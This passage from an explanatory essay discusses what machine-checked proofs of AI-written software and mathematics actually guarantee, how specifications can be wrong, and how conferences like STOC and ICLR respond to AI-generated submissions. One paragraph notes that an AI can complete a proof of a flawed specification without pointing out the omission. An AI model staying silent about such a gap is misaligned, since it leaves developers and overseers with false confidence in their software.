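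The proofs guarantee less than the phrase "123 safe libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, each test program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. A library that resizes photographs could meet this standard and still produce incorrect images.

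The specification can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a machine can prove it. The developer should also have required that the output contain the same items as the input. An AI can complete the proof without pointing out the omission.

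Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people can skip the proofs but must still examine the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this burden by proving facts about the compiled program that the processor runs. They therefore didn't have to trust the compiler, which translates the developer's code into that program and can introduce bugs. Keles notes that well-known verified systems have had bugs despite extensive expert review. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, far more software will be labeled "verified" without that scrutiny.

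Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar point on the blog of Runtime Verification, a formal verification company. They say the hard part is now choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Human attention is still the limit, but people can check much more if they can read a page of specification instead of thousands of pages of proof.

When many tasks share one specification, human work stays constant while output grows. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a project that translated material from one proof language to another. A person defines once how to generate the requirement that each translation must meet, and machines can then check any number of translations. But a mistake in the shared specification affects every task. The method also suits translation unusually well, because the original defines what a correct result is. A new feature for a hospital's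 booking system has no original to match, so someone has to work out what patients and staff need.

Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that people understand programs less when agents write them, and gives this as one reason for the new interest in verification. If the specification is perfect, a proof can replace that understanding as a source of confidence that the program works. But it doesn't help a developer who later has to decide whether the program should work differently.

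### Paying to keep people involved

Institutions can also choose to keep humans involved even at some economic loss. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more value is lost by following a rule, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind others.

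This is less of a problem for an institution that controls something people can't get elsewhere, such as an academic conference. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before. It now allows each author at most 20 submissions, and only one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field, so a newcomer with two good papers has to hold one back. Researchers accept such limits because they want the recognition the conference gives. A software company that limited its customers to 20 requests would lose them to a rival.

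Limits of this kind don't guarantee a manageable load. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, capped submissions at five per author for 2027. It had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years, and its committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

### Mathematics after machine-checked proofs

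Mathematics is close to an ideal case for leaving proofs to machines. The statement of a famous problem is usually short, and many experts know it well, so they can confirm that the version in the computer matches it. In 2026 AI solved major open problems in many fields of mathematics, and proof checkers confirmed some of the solutions. There would be little left to worry about if people needed only correctness.

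Many leading mathematicians are worried all the same. In a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can solve major problems but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They write that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Peter Scholze, one of the 25, had made the same point about the purpose of research in comments to Universiteit Leiden (2026).

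The proxy used to work because people had to understand a problem to solve it. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and, according to Anthropic, took months of painstaking work to verify. In that time the checkers also learned how the proof worked, and others could then simplify the ideas, lecture on them and pass them to students. With proof-checking software, people can be certain that a proof is correct without learning how it works. The declaration also criticizes companies for rushing to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work.

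Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, a result about the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks an AI's proof may also take a whole community to interpret, and he doesn't think this is necessarily a flaw.

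The comparison is fair for individuals, but people wrote the classification, so each part had at least one author who could explain it. A new AI proof may have no part that anyone understands until someone studies it. Mathematicians can study it later, with AI helping to explain the steps, and the proof remains valid in the meantime. The danger is that new results arrive faster than people can understand them, and that mathematicians get little credit for explaining a problem that is already solved.

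How much this matters depends on what people want to do with the result. An engineer who only needs a theorem to hold can rely on the proof checker, but a mathematician deciding which problem to attack next, or whether a method would work elsewhere, needs to know why the theorem holds. The same is true of control over AI more generally. A manager who installs a verified library, and whose only reason for trusting it is that the checker approved it, can be right to trust it without being informed. That is enough until the manager faces a question the specification didn't cover.

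STOC requires a video with every 2027 submission in which an author explains the work, so that authors show they understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that people can now use AI to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors may be unable to answer basic questions at the conference, where talks are meant for others to learn from. The committee calls its new rules experiments.

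STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20- to 30-minute video with the author visible on screen. Authors may use AI to prepare slides but must give the talk themselves. Reviewers still judge mainly the paper, and the video can't repair a gap in it. They don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, whatever the paper's technical merits.

The rule puts most of the work on authors, so it can handle many papers. If one committee member watched each video, the 99 members would spend about seven hours each. Authors could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote for them, though someone who learns it well enough to talk clearly for 25 minutes has probably understood a good deal. The committee also fears that some authors will be unable to answer questions, and a recording doesn't test that. A ten-minute live interview would test it better, but interviews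 for all 1,665 papers would take nearly 280 hours of expert time, even with only one expert at each.
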